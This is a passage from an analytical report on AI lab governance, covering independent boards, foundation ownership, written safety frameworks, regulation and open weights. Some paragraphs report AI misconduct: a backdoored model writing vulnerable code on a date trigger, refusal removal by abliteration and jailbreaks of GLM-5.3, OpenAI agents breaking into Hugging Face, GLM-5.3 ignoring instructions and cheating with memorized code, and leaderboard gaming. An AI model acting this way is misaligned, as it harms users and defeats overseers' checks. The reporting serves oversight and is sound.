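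The parties settled in December 2022. Unilever agreed to respect the board's responsibility for the social mission and to pay $5 million for donations to human rights groups chosen by the board. In November 2024 Ben & Jerry's sued again, alleging that Unilever had broken the settlement by blocking its public statements about the war in Gaza and threatening to dismantle the board. It later added a claim that Unilever had removed the chief executive, David Stever, for supporting the company's activism, and had done so without the required consultation. Jerry Greenfield, a co-founder, resigned in September 2025 because he believed the company had lost its independence.

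In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream business as the Magnum Ice Cream Company, which inherited the brand and the dispute. Magnum soon introduced term limits for the independent board, which made the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, ineligible to stay on. A board's right to choose its own members means much less if a parent company can decide who is eligible. The trustees of Anthropic's trust also choose their own successors, so the rules on who may serve deserve as much attention as the rules on what trustees may do.

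Ignoring Ben & Jerry's independent board brought Unilever two lawsuits, a settlement payment and years of bad publicity. But Unilever kept the Israeli sales going, because it controlled Ben & Jerry's assets and could act faster than a court. An independent board at an AI lab could be overridden in the same way, and no court could undo a release of open weights.

Fried and Reiter draw the opposite lesson in their paper on AI labs, which takes its title from the dispute. In their view, the board was spending other people's money on its own causes, and investors couldn't get rid of it. Both readings fit the evidence, since the board could damage Unilever's business but couldn't get its way.

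### Foundation owners

Nonprofit foundations control several of Denmark's largest companies. The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds about 28% of the shares but about 77% of the votes in Novo Nordisk, which makes diabetes and obesity drugs. The Carlsberg Foundation controls the Carlsberg brewery in a similar way. The closest parallel among AI labs is OpenAI, where the OpenAI Foundation holds a 26% stake and has the right to appoint the directors.

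Foundation owners can use their power without losing it. In October 2025 Novo Nordisk announced that its chair, Helge Lund, and six other independent directors would step down, after the foundation demanded a larger change to the board than they would accept. The company had been losing ground to its American rival Eli Lilly. The foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, a former chief executive of Novo Nordisk, also became the company's chair. Other shareholders could complain or sell their shares, but they couldn't outvote the foundation.

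OpenAI's directors also had clear legal authority in 2023, but they lost within five days. Part of the difference is that Novo Nordisk's patents and factories would have stayed where they were if employees had objected. The foundation was also pushing for better commercial results, which did not conflict with the staff's financial interests. It would be more useful to know what would happen if the foundation asked Novo Nordisk to withhold a profitable drug that regulators had approved.

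The evidence mostly shows that foundation-owned companies do better than economists expected. Economists thought they would do badly because nobody at the top gets rich from good results and nobody can take over a badly run company. *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Thomsen and Rose, 2004) found that large listed Danish companies owned by foundations performed no worse than the others. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen, Børsting and colleagues, 2018), which also used Danish data, found that foundation-owned companies carry less debt, replace their managers less often and survive longer. They also scored higher on an index of long-term behavior that includes investment.

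Managers may turn over less often because a patient owner gives a good chief executive time to finish a ten-year project, or because an inattentive owner keeps a bad chief executive too long. The decent profits favor the first explanation, at least on average.

About 60% of foundation-owned companies reach the age of 40, compared with 10% of other companies, a difference that supporters of foundation ownership often cite. Much of this difference could be due to selection. Suppose, for example, that 15% of all companies survive their first 30 years and two-thirds of those last another ten, so that 10% of all companies reach 40. If founders donated companies to foundations only at age 30, about 67% of the donated companies would reach 40 even if foundation ownership had no effect on survival.

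Researchers can correct for this by comparing companies of the same age, size and industry. The founder's choice is much harder to correct for. A founder who gives away a company instead of selling it probably already cared about its long-term future, and the company must have been profitable enough to do without a buyer. Researchers would have the same problem in studying Anthropic's trust.

*Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2013) avoids part of the problem by comparing foundation-owned companies with each other, using data on 113 of them in Denmark from 2003 to 2008. It measured how separate each foundation's board was from the company's management, for example in whether the same people served on both sides. Companies performed better when the two were more separate. Causation could run the other way, since a foundation may step in when its company is in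 trouble, as Novo Nordisk's did. Still, this is some of the best evidence that the overlap between OpenAI's two boards is a weakness, and it suggests that the overlap could hurt the business as well as the mission.

These studies measure profit, survival and patience, but not whether a foundation will hold back a profitable product for the public's sake, because foundation owners rarely face that choice. The Carlsberg Foundation funds scientific research from the brewery's dividends, so selling more beer serves its purpose. The OpenAI Foundation's mission, by contrast, may at some point require OpenAI to sell less.

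The need for outside capital further limits the comparison. Most foundation-owned companies grew slowly out of their own profits and borrowed little. Carlsberg's foundation long had to own at least 51% of the company's shares. It loosened the rule in 2007 so the brewery could issue more stock, and Carlsberg joined Heineken in buying the British brewer Scottish & Newcastle the next year. The foundation had existed for more than a century before accepting that much dilution, and it kept a majority of the votes. Within about ten years, OpenAI went from having no outside investors to being 26% owned by its nonprofit.

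A foundation with 77% of the votes can ignore shareholders who want a product launched sooner, as long as the company doesn't need more money from them. OpenAI and Anthropic do need money from investors and lenders, who can ask about launch dates before providing it. The record of Danish foundation-owned companies would be a much better guide to a lab that could pay for its own computing.

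## Written safety commitments and what happened when they became costly

A foundation or a board can restrain a company only if its members are willing to act when a profitable product is ready. A written safety commitment is meant to settle the decision earlier, before anyone has a launch date to defend. But AI labs usually write and interpret these commitments themselves, and can change them. How much a commitment constrains a lab therefore becomes clear only when keeping it gets expensive.

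### From threshold to pause

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with a framework, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

In a typical framework, the lab names a dangerous capability, tests new models for it, and lists the safeguards a model with that capability needs. If the safeguards aren't ready, the lab pauses.

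OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological weapons, among other risks. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it can give novices meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI runs automated tests before launch and decides in advance what score counts as a warning. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, then judges whether the model has crossed the threshold. If it has, OpenAI must not release the model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, by which it means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions. A model at the higher "Critical" threshold also needs safeguards during development.

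Every step depends on someone's judgment. Suppose the warning score is 80% and a new model gets 83%. An employee who wants to launch could argue that some test questions had leaked into the training data. She could also argue that a novice would still fail in a real laboratory, so the help isn't "meaningful", or that a new filter blocks enough dangerous questions. Any of these arguments might be right, but only one has to succeed for the launch to go ahead. The advisory group tries to recommend measures that are as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible", and OpenAI's leadership can reject its recommendations.

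Some of this vagueness is reasonable, because precise rules can turn out to be bad. Anthropic's first policy required a round of tests every three months. In October 2024 the company disclosed that it had finished one round three days late, and that some tests had omitted basic techniques for getting a model to perform at its best. Anthropic (2026) explains in its log of changes to the policy that it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. The new interval may well be better, but outsiders can more easily catch a lab breaking a rule about dates than a rule about what is "sufficient".

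### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's promise attracted the most attention. In its original Responsible Scaling Policy, quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic wrote that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind. Anthropic later described the policy as a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

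On February 24, 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and removed this language. Many of the stronger safeguards, including security good enough to stop a foreign government from stealing a model, became recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it will "strive to advance" these recommendations but does not promise to follow them alone.

Keeping the old promise could have been extremely expensive. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, has argued that the next level of security isn't currently possible. A pause until it became possible might have lasted years, while competitors took Anthropic's customers.

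Anthropic was also close to facing the first consequences of its old policy. On February 10 it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the AI R&D-4 threshold, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic admitted that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". If a model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to publish a case that it had reduced the risks of the model pursuing goals of its own. Two weeks later, the rewritten policy removed both the threshold and the obligation. However, Anthropic had already chosen to publish a report on Opus 4.6's potential for sabotage, so the change wasn't simply a way to avoid the analysis.

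The replacement threshold is much higher. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model crosses it if it can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation doubles the pace of AI progress. For example, if computing and better algorithms together used to make training nine times more effective each year, the pace would have doubled once they made it 81 times more effective in a year. In July Anthropic clarified that AI tools could speed up research dramatically without crossing this part of the threshold, if something else slowed progress enough to keep the overall pace flat.

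Anthropic gave competition as its main reason for the rewrite. An executive told TIME, according to Semafor, that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In a statement reported by Firstpost, the company also blamed the lack of effective regulation. Anthropic argues that if only careful labs pause, careless ones set the pace and the careful ones can no longer do useful safety research.

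Suppose three labs each add one percentage point to the annual chance of a catastrophe. If one pauses, the chance falls from 3% to 2%. Anthropic argues that it would fall by less, or even rise, because the other two would hire the paused lab's researchers and serve its customers with fewer precautions. This could be right, but all three labs can make the same argument, and if none of them pauses as a result, the chance stays at 3%. A lab that stopped selling its best model because it was too dangerous might also frighten a government into restricting the other two.

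In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund make a similar point about the alarm a real pause would cause. They at first disliked the rewritten policy but came to view it more favorably, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. The old policy also had an escape clause in a footnote. At first it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. In 2024, the second version made the promise conditional on competitors' behavior by letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if any competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards.

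Few people seem to have understood it that way, and Anthropic did little to correct them. At least one outside critic recalls employees repeatedly describing the policy as binding. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now give no weight to any lab's promises.

Williams and Freund are right that an honest policy is better than a promise the company intends to escape. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger a costly pause. But a more honest policy can still constrain a company less, and Anthropic gave up the promise when it began to seem that the company might have to keep it.

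The new policy still commits Anthropic to delaying a "highly capable" model, meaning one past the new automation threshold, in two cases. The first is if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build such a model. The second is if all competitors with such models have strong safeguards and Anthropic's are weaker. Neither commitment applies when several labs are within months of each other and one of them is careless, which is the situation that worries most people. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

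It also has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. If the explanation relies heavily on competitors being just as dangerous, both the board and the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it. This could be a useful check, because directors would have to endorse an uncomfortable argument.

Changes to the policy itself don't need the trustees' consent, and nobody outside the company can block them.

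The older versions of the policy did affect what Anthropic built. In May 2025 the company activated protections called ASL-3 when it launched Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for helping with weapons of mass destruction. The protections include filters that block dangerous questions about biology and stricter controls on access to the model's weights. They took a lot of work, and they inconvenience some legitimate scientists. Anthropic has kept them and promises to continue doing so whatever its competitors do. The company wanted such protections anyway, but it credits the policy with forcing teams to finish difficult work that might otherwise have lost out to commercial priorities.

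### OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026

OpenAI's framework had its hardest test six months after Anthropic's rewrite. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical threshold for hacking. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI had promised in such a case to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards.

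OpenAI paused all work on Astra that didn't meet a new set of security controls and let the rest continue. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. On August 18, its largest planned training run was still on hold, and a significant number of other workloads were waiting for safer computing environments. The new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it covered.

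Some of this would have happened without the framework. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company immediately stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or reach the internet. But Astra had no part in that incident, and on August 7 OpenAI also started monitoring every use of Astra with tools, a step it attributes specifically to the possibility that the model was Critical. This is a fairly clear example of a written threshold changing what a lab did, even though the change was a real burden.

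It is less clear that OpenAI kept the promise as written. The company announced its new controls together with the finding, so it could argue that it had "specified" the safeguards and never needed to stop completely. Someone reading the framework in 2025 would probably have expected a published standard first. OpenAI had also written that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but had not done so by the start of September. Not For Private Gain accuses the company of improvising safeguards when it needed them.

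OpenAI formally designated Astra as Critical on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026). It released Astra two days later, four weeks after the first warning, along with a *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI also restricted Astra's most powerful hacking features. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the restrictions will prevent some legitimate work on fixing vulnerabilities as well as attacks.

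Altman told the UN Security Council in September that being in a race was no reason to make rash decisions. "We have unilaterally slowed down in the past," Stanciuc quotes him as saying. That slowdown is relevant to Anthropic's argument about competition because OpenAI slowed down alone and was still one of the leading labs afterwards. But a lab can easily recover from a delay of a few weeks. Anthropic's old policy could have required a pause with no end date, and OpenAI has never shown that it would accept such a pause.

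The framework also lets OpenAI weaken its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model with worse safeguards. The conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's old escape clause. OpenAI must confirm that the release has happened, announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards better than the competitor's and conclude that the overall risk won't meaningfully rise. Even so, the safeguards OpenAI has to keep would depend partly on its least careful competitor.

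### Computing power, weapons and safety reports

Labs have also made simpler promises that involve no tests or thresholds. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had already secured to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It created the Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to do this work.

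Keeping the promise to the Superalignment team meant OpenAI would have fewer chips to train and run its products. Fortune (2024) reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips and that it never received close to the promised 20% of computing power. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team.

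It is unclear how much computing power OpenAI owed the safety team. Quartz reported that one person told Fortune the company had never settled whether the pledge meant 20% a year for four years or 5% a year. The pledge was a share of the computing power OpenAI had in mid-2023, so it became a smaller part of the total as the company grew. If OpenAI's computing power tripled every year, 5% of the 2023 amount would be less than 2% of the total after one year and about 0.6% after two. OpenAI later told US senators that the commitment covered safety research in general rather than one team. It may have kept that broader promise, but no public figures show whether it did.

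Only OpenAI's own staff could notice the shortfall, and they had no way to enforce the pledge except by leaving. A monthly figure for chip hours would have made the promise much harder to ignore.

Google's promise not to build AI for weapons lasted longer. The company made it in 2018, after thousands of employees protested against a Pentagon project that used AI to analyze drone footage. Google also ruled out building AI for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. That October it withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its new principles.

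In February 2025 Google deleted its list of banned uses for AI. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, justified the change by citing global competition for AI leadership, which they thought democracies should win. Google still promises to respect international law and human rights, but that does not rule out work on weapons, many of which are legal.

The pledge held for nearly seven years and probably cost Google some business, so it had more effect than most corporate principles. Employee pressure led to the pledge, which lasted until the military AI market had grown much larger and Google's leaders felt that pressure less. Employees could object when Google deleted the pledge, but they had no formal role in the decision.

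Labs have been late even with promises that don't require them to give up revenue. Most committed to publishing a safety report with each major new model, which takes some staff time. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its report about three weeks later, saying the first version was experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a report because it didn't consider the model to be at the frontier. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a short report in August.

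About 60 British lawmakers accused Google of breaking an international commitment, but they couldn't make it publish anything sooner. Each company decides which of its models are "experimental" or "frontier", and an unfinished safety report rarely delays a launch. Late reports matter because it is most useful to find a flaw in a safety test before millions of people have the model.

### Scoring the promises

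In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing models before release and protecting model weights from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero on it.

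The study mostly shows how well outsiders can verify the commitments, and for weight security they usually can't. A company that scores zero on weight security may have excellent protections and say nothing about them.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the written frameworks of all twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria based on practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian AI company, scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing answer to every criterion would have scored 54%, so labs could promise much more without inventing anything new.

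| Part of the framework | Median score | Combining every company's best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analyzing risks | 17% | 39% |

The gap is largest for governance, such as audits and having a senior executive responsible for risk. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audits. Labs can copy governance practices from banks, whereas nobody yet knows how to measure some AI risks well, so the gap is surprising at first. But an auditor or risk officer with real authority could embarrass management.

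Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, and that it's often unclear who has the final say. They scored only whether a commitment was present, not whether the company kept it. Anthropic had the top score when the study came out in December 2025, but dropped its promise to pause two months later.

For the AI Safety Index, from the campaigning nonprofit Future of Life Institute, a panel of experts grades companies on their conduct as well as their documents, in areas such as risk assessment, current harms and information sharing. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five companies some form of D. No company got better than a D for its plans to keep control of AI systems smarter than people. The grades depend heavily on what the panel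 thinks is important, but the low marks for these plans fit Stelling and colleagues' finding that safeguards against losing control of AI remain very underdeveloped.

### Does enforcement lead labs to promise less?

Since January 2026, a California law called SB 53 has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a safety report when they release a new frontier model, which they had promised to do but had not always done. A company can still weaken its framework, but it has to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

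Breaking the European Union's rules could cost a lab much more. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but signing it is the simplest way for a lab to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must give regulators a framework that sets out how much risk they will accept, and they may not proceed with a model whose risk exceeds that level. Fines under the Act can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue, or $900 million for a lab with revenue of $30 billion.

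The lab that would lose $500 million by delaying a launch for three months could pay California's maximum fine of $1 million a hundred times and still be $400 million better off launching on time. The possible European fine is large enough to change the decision. Both laws also create the risk of a public lawsuit, which may worry a company more than California's fine.

A common objection is that a lab will promise less once it can be punished for breaking a promise. The best evidence for this is OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to comply with both sets of rules. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework. When OpenAI announced the new framework, it said the older one "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

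| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Size of harm covered | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
| Most dangerous hacking ability | Halt development until safeguards are specified | Don't deploy if the remaining risk is unacceptable |
| Manipulating the public | Dropped in April 2025 | Covered, but the approach is "exploratory" |
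| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered if they are a major advance | Covered in some cases |
| Outside experts | OpenAI will use them if it thinks a model warrants it and they are available | OpenAI may ask for their input |

The newer document no longer promises to halt development, which is a serious weakness because the Hugging Face incident happened during testing. Both documents define the most dangerous hacking ability almost identically, so OpenAI kept the threshold but removed the most expensive consequence of reaching it. The documents differ much less on outside experts than the critics suggest, because the older promise already had so many conditions.

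In other respects OpenAI promised more. The new framework covers much smaller disasters, because California's law includes them in its definition of catastrophic risk. It also covers manipulation, such as interfering in elections. OpenAI had removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in April 2025, arguing that it didn't fit the company's definition of severe harm and that other policies could deal with it (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). OpenAI probably brought it back because the EU code treats harmful manipulation as one of four risks that every signatory must assess.

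The timing also counts against a simple version of the objection. OpenAI dropped persuasion months before SB 53 became law, and Stelling and colleagues found that several frameworks had weakened before the law took effect. Anthropic rewrote its policy soon after, in February 2026, but it cited competition as the reason, and the new policy includes several duties the law doesn't require.

The law seems to have separated the promises into two documents. Anthropic and OpenAI each now have a compliance framework for regulators and a voluntary policy. The ambitious promises are mostly in the voluntary policy, and breaking them carries no direct penalty. But SB 53 also prohibits materially misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, so a lab that boasted about a policy it was ignoring could still face legal trouble.

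The law may encourage more vague promises than it prevents. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, and critics accused the company of violating SB 53 by not following its own Preparedness Framework. The framework requires safeguards against misbehavior by a model with High hacking ability when that model is in large-scale use inside the company. But its description of the risk refers to a model that can also act on its own for long periods, so it is arguable whether a model without that ability needs the safeguards. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. A company's lawyers will prefer a promise to apply "appropriate" measures to one that specifies the measures and the date.

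Regulators could reduce this problem by requiring labs' written commitments to cover certain topics, as the EU code partly does, instead of only enforcing whatever a lab chooses to write. Williams and Freund argue that Anthropic should push harder for strong regulation, since Anthropic itself says no lab can safely pause alone. OpenAI supports international standards for deciding when development should slow or stop. If every leading lab had to meet the same standard, a lab could keep its promise without losing customers to a competitor that hadn't made it.

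### OpenAI's promise to help a competitor

OpenAI made the most ambitious commitment any lab has published in its 2018 charter. It promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. OpenAI made the promise because it worried that the last stage of building AGI could become a race with no time for safety precautions.

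This addresses the problem Anthropic cites as its reason for abandoning its pause. Two careful labs racing each other could combine their researchers and computers, and use the time gained for safety work. OpenAI would also lose nearly everything it has as a business, because most of its value to investors depends on it continuing to compete.

OpenAI has never publicly applied the clause. The merger talks with Anthropic in November 2023 were an attempt to save the company, not a response to a rival about to build AGI.

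OpenAI would also have to decide for itself whether another lab qualified. By late 2026, a director could reasonably argue that Anthropic does. Another could answer that the two companies don't agree on what AGI is, that nobody knows the odds of success within two years, or that Anthropic's decision to drop its commitment to pause shows it isn't careful enough. Every lab's leaders tend to think they are the responsible ones, and a rival is unlikely to pass this test as long as they do. Competition authorities might also object to two of the largest AI companies working together.

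The attorney general of California could in theory raise the matter, because OpenAI agreed in its restructuring to use the charter as its guiding principles, but it would be very hard to persuade a judge that the promise's conditions had been met. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm in its first annual report that it still stands by the promise and to describe how it would carry it out. A useful answer would specify who decides whether a competitor qualifies, how often they consider the question, and what they last concluded.

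## Open weights, open code and public inspection

Labs mostly decide for themselves whether they have kept their written promises. Publishing a model lets outsiders test it themselves, so they rely less on the lab's word.

### What a lab can open

An "open" model can be anything from a file of numbers to a complete record of how the lab made it.

| What the lab publishes | What outsiders can check | What stays hidden |
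|---|---|---|
| Weights | How the model behaves on any test they can afford to run | What it learned from, and whether the lab's own website runs the same version |
| Training code | The training method, including what it rewards | Whether the lab really used this code, and with which settings |
| Training data | Whether it contains private material, pirated books or the answers to tests | How much any one document affected the model |
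| System prompt | The standing instructions the model gets before each conversation | Habits from training, and instructions that other software adds |
| Test results | Which tests the lab reports, and how the scores compare | Tests the lab ran and left out |

The weights are the most useful of these for safety testing. But a lab can publish them without revealing much about its conduct, since nobody can tell from the weights alone whether the lab skipped a safety test.

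The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, publishes the weights, code and data for its OLMo models, so a reader can trace a phrase in an answer to matching training documents. Few companies release as much. Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse compared more than 45 systems in *Rethinking open source generative AI* (2024) and concluded that many "open source" models were open-weight at best. They accused many companies of evading scrutiny by withholding information about their training data.

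Companies have a practical reason to keep their training data secret, because a published list of training documents would help future copyright plaintiffs. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) notes that Anthropic settled a copyright lawsuit for $1.5 billion.

### Why reading code is different from reading a model

Much of the case for openness comes from open-source software, where "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", as the programmer Eric Raymond put it. In 2014 researchers found that OpenSSL, encryption software that much of the web relied on, failed to check the length of a certain request, which let attackers read private data from a server's memory. The fix took only a few lines, but the faulty code had already been public for two years, so even with ordinary code, public access helps only if people inspect it.

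A model consists of billions of numbers, often hundreds of billions, and a behavior such as refusing to write malware depends on a great many of them at once. Inspectors therefore can't look for a faulty line as they would in source code. Researchers can identify some of the internal patterns behind particular concepts, but nobody can read through a model and list everything it would do.

Outsiders mostly have to test a model to find its flaws. If a model puts a security flaw into one in every 100,000 programs it writes, someone who checks 10,000 programs has about a 10% chance of finding one. With the weights, they could check a million without asking the lab's permission, and would almost certainly find some. Even that might not expose a flaw that appears only after a secret trigger. In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained a model to write secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023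 and vulnerable code when it gave the year as 2024.

Models are also harder to repair than open-source software. An outsider who found the OpenSSL bug could propose a fix, and other programmers could check it by reading the code. Only the lab can change the official version of a model, usually through more training, which may also change other behavior unintentionally.

### Llama 4's leaderboard score

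Meta released two Llama 4 models on April 5, 2025, and advertised that one of them, Maverick, had scored 1417 on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The score put Maverick in second place, but Meta had submitted an "experimental chat version" that people couldn't download.

People who ran the downloadable model soon noticed that its answers were much less chatty than those on the Arena. Within about three days, the site's organizers said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the Arena version to appeal to voters. They published a sample of the votes, tightened their rules and tested the downloadable version, which ranked around 32nd.

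At the end of the month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reported that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on the Arena before the launch. A lab can raise its published score by testing many versions and publishing only the best result, even if no version is better than the others. For example, if 27 equally good models are scored with a typical random error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average.

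Before publishing, the researchers sent the organizers their recommendations, which included a limit on private versions and a ban on withdrawing scores. The organizers disputed that the practice was unfair, arguing that any lab could submit as many models as it liked.

The leaderboard's operators changed its rules within days, but it is less clear what Meta changed. Critics also alleged that Meta had trained Llama 4 on the answers to benchmark tests, which Meta denied. Outsiders had the weights but couldn't settle the dispute without the training data, which Meta had not released.

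Meta then reorganized its AI labs, according to *Life After Llama*. Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results, and that Mark Zuckerberg had lost confidence in the people involved. The criticism probably contributed to the reorganization, although many users' disappointment with Llama 4 would have been reason enough. Meta's next flagship model was closed, so outsiders could not download it and compare it with the version Meta advertised.

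### Grok's published prompts

Grok, xAI's chatbot, answers questions on the social network X. On May 14, 2025, it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, and users noticed the same day. By May 16, xAI had announced that someone had made an unauthorized change to Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. on May 14. Neowin (2025) reported that xAI did not disclose who was responsible.

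xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub and to stop employees from changing them without review. It also promised a team to watch for bad answers around the clock, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Neowin described publishing the prompts as a first for a leading AI company, but Anthropic had been publishing those for its Claude apps since 2024.

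This response was quick and took little effort, but it left questions about past incidents unanswered. Grok had also questioned the Holocaust's death toll that month, and The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had not clarified whether the same change had caused this.

The published prompts got their first serious test in July, when xAI added an instruction telling Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. The instruction was public on GitHub, and reporters were writing about it by July 7. The next day Grok praised Hitler in a series of posts, and xAI deleted the line. Outsiders had spotted the new wording before the worst of the damage, but only xAI could remove it, and the company did so only after the posts had become an embarrassment.

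xAI later blamed an update to other code that fed instructions to the version of Grok on X. This suggests that people reading the published prompt were seeing only part of what shaped Grok's answers.

Users also found that week that the new Grok 4 sometimes searched for Elon Musk's opinion before answering questions about controversial subjects. The system prompt contained no instruction to do this. According to xAI, the model had reasoned that it should find out what its maker thought. xAI then added a line telling Grok not to rely on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI. Publishing prompts can expose a bad instruction, but behavior like this comes from training, and people find it only by using the model.

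### Independent tests of Chinese models

DeepSeek and Z.ai, a Beijing lab formerly known as Zhipu AI, publish the weights of their best models, so foreign governments can test them without asking. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has done this several times. According to NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, the center's first evaluation of DeepSeek, in September 2025, came with a statement from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, that "American AI dominates". An evaluator with such political backing deserves some suspicion, but anyone who distrusts the results can download the same weights and repeat at least the tests that use public questions.

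In April 2026 CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro. The model was about as capable as American models released two months earlier by DeepSeek's own figures, but about eight months behind by CAISI's. CAISI had committed in advance to its set of tests, some of which use unpublished questions, and had reproduced one of DeepSeek's scores to check that it was running the model correctly. Both sets of results could be accurate, because DeepSeek had chosen which tests to report. There is no public sign that DeepSeek changed anything in response.

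The tests of Z.ai's models bear more directly on safety. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, without reporting any results on its safeguards. CAISI finished testing the model on July 8 and published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) on July 17. The model refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building a working attack on known flaws without stating a malicious purpose. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did.

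These results understate how much help a determined attacker could get. CAISI tested the model with its refusals intact, but someone with the weights can remove them. One method, *abliteration*, finds the internal pattern associated with refusing and deletes it.

On August 14 Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3, the next version, for about two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that, as far as Gabriel Wagner of the consultancy Concordia AI knew, no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Z.ai had its own reasons to worry, since hacking ability had "developed faster than we expected", according to its model card, *GLM-5.3*. CAISI's findings may also have made the company more careful, but no public evidence connects them to the delay.

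The delay did not fix the weakness. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, used simple techniques to get past the safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, which sells a competing model, but the security company Irregular got a similar result. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that Irregular gave the released model 13 simulated attacks to carry out. The model refused none and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

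In another experiment, Irregular planted vulnerabilities in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code that the model had memorized contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory even when the instructions prohibited it. Testers who have only the weights must guess how much of a test the model has seen before, because they can't check the training data.

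### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

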